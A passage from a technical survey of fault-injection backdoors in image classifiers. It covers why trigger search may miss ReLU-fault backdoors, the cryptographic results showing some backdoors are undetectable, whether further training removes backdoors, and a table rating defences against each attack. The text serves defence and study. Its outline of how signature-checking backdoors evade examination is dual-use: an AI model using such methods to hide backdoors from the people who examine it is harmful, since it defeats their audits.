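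FooBaR's backdoor has no fixed pattern. It is triggered when a group of neurons outputs zero, which a small patch usually can't cause because the rest of the image still activates them. The search might have to cover most of the image to trigger the backdoor, while a much smaller mask could produce the target class, an 8, in the ordinary way by adding features of that digit. The search would then report a normal mask size. The attack might still make the target class easier to reach in general, which would shrink the mask, but nobody seems to have tested this. The LATCH detectors also mostly missed triggers deep inside the network.

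The owner could run the same search on neurons instead of pixels. For each class, the program would look for the smallest group of neurons that makes the network assign most images to that class when they all output zero. An unusually small group would be suspicious. This would extend the test Breier and colleagues proposed, because the owner wouldn't need to know which neurons the attacker had chosen. This search is untested, and clean networks may also contain small groups with this effect.

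### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves in two settings that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

In the first, the examiner can query the model but can't look inside it. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. For example, the lowest-order bits of a 28 × 28 greyscale image can hold 784 bits, enough for a common 512-bit signature, and changing them makes no visible difference to the image. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. If nobody can forge signatures, no feasible number of queries will reveal an input on which the two models differ.

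In the second setting, the examiner sees all the weights and the training data. The result applies to certain simple models whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden structure, then trains the model with the prescribed algorithm and data. For one such type of model, telling a tampered model from a clean one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

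The known fault attacks meet neither set of assumptions. Forcing ReLUs to zero or flipping a few dozen weights doesn't build a signature checker, and an examiner can look for FooBaR's backdoor with simple queries such as black images. The second result would require an attacker to control a whole layer's random numbers precisely, which is far beyond the faults that researchers have produced.

Altered software could change a model's initial weights by replacing the random number generator. The owner could detect this by recomputing the weights from a recorded seed with independent code, as long as the attacker didn't choose the seed.

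The theorem therefore rules out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but it does not show that backdoors from fault attacks are hard to find.

### Does further training remove the backdoor?

Retraining from scratch on a trusted machine would remove the backdoor, but it takes as much compute as the original run. Continuing to train the infected model on clean data takes less, but the evidence that this removes the backdoor varies between attacks.

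Further training is a poor remedy for weight flips. DeepVenom's backdoor faded if the attacker stopped after the first round of flips but barely weakened after the full attack, and the *WBP* backdoor survived ten times the usual training. Resetting weights that had moved implausibly far might work better.

For ReLU faults, the only evidence is DeepBaR's retraining experiment, which had no control. There seem to be no results for FooBaR or for flips in feature maps.

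Theory suggests that training on clean data alone would weaken a ReLU backdoor slowly. The network already classifies clean images well, and these images rarely make the faulted neurons output zero, so training on them does very little to correct the network's response when those neurons do output zero.

The owner could provide that evidence by setting a layer to zero in software and training the network to give every class the same probability. With ten classes and a learning rate of 0.1, about 130 updates would reduce the target class's probability from 90% to 15% when the zeroed layer is the last one before the output. The owner could repeat this for every layer. Nobody seems to have tried this method, and it might not remove a backdoor that depends on only part of a layer.

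### Attacks and defences compared

In the table, "measured" means that someone tested the defence against that kind of attack, and "argued" means that the answer follows from how the defence and the attack work. The first four defences operate during training and the rest afterwards.

| Defence | ReLU skip | Feature-map flip | Weight flip | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on matrix products | misses it (argued) | misses flips before the checksum (argued) | misses it (argued) | misses most changes (argued) |
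| Running each operation twice | works unless both copies fail alike (argued) | misses flips that both copies read (argued) | misses most flips (argued) | misses it (argued) |
| Error-correcting memory | misses it (argued) | corrects single flips (argued) | corrects single flips (argued) | misses it (argued) |
| Limits on weights | misses it (argued) | misses it (argued) | weakens it until the attacker adapts (measured) | unknown |
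| Exact replay of 1% of steps | works (argued) | works if many batches are faulty (argued) | usually misses it (argued) | misses it if the replay uses the same code (argued) |
| Full replay with independent code | works (argued) | works (argued) | works (argued) | works (argued) |
| Comparing checkpoints weight by weight | misses it (argued) | unknown | finds large changes (argued) | unknown |
| Silencing whole layers in software | finds whole-layer attacks (argued) | misses it (argued) | misses it (argued) | finds only code that silences layers (argued) |
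| Trigger search | probably misses it (argued) | may find it (argued) | may find it (argued) | depends on the trigger (argued) |
| Further training | success fell in one test without a control (measured) | unknown | mostly fails (measured) | fails if the code remains (argued) |
| Retraining from scratch on a trusted machine | works (argued) | works (argued) | works (argued) | fails if the code remains (argued) |
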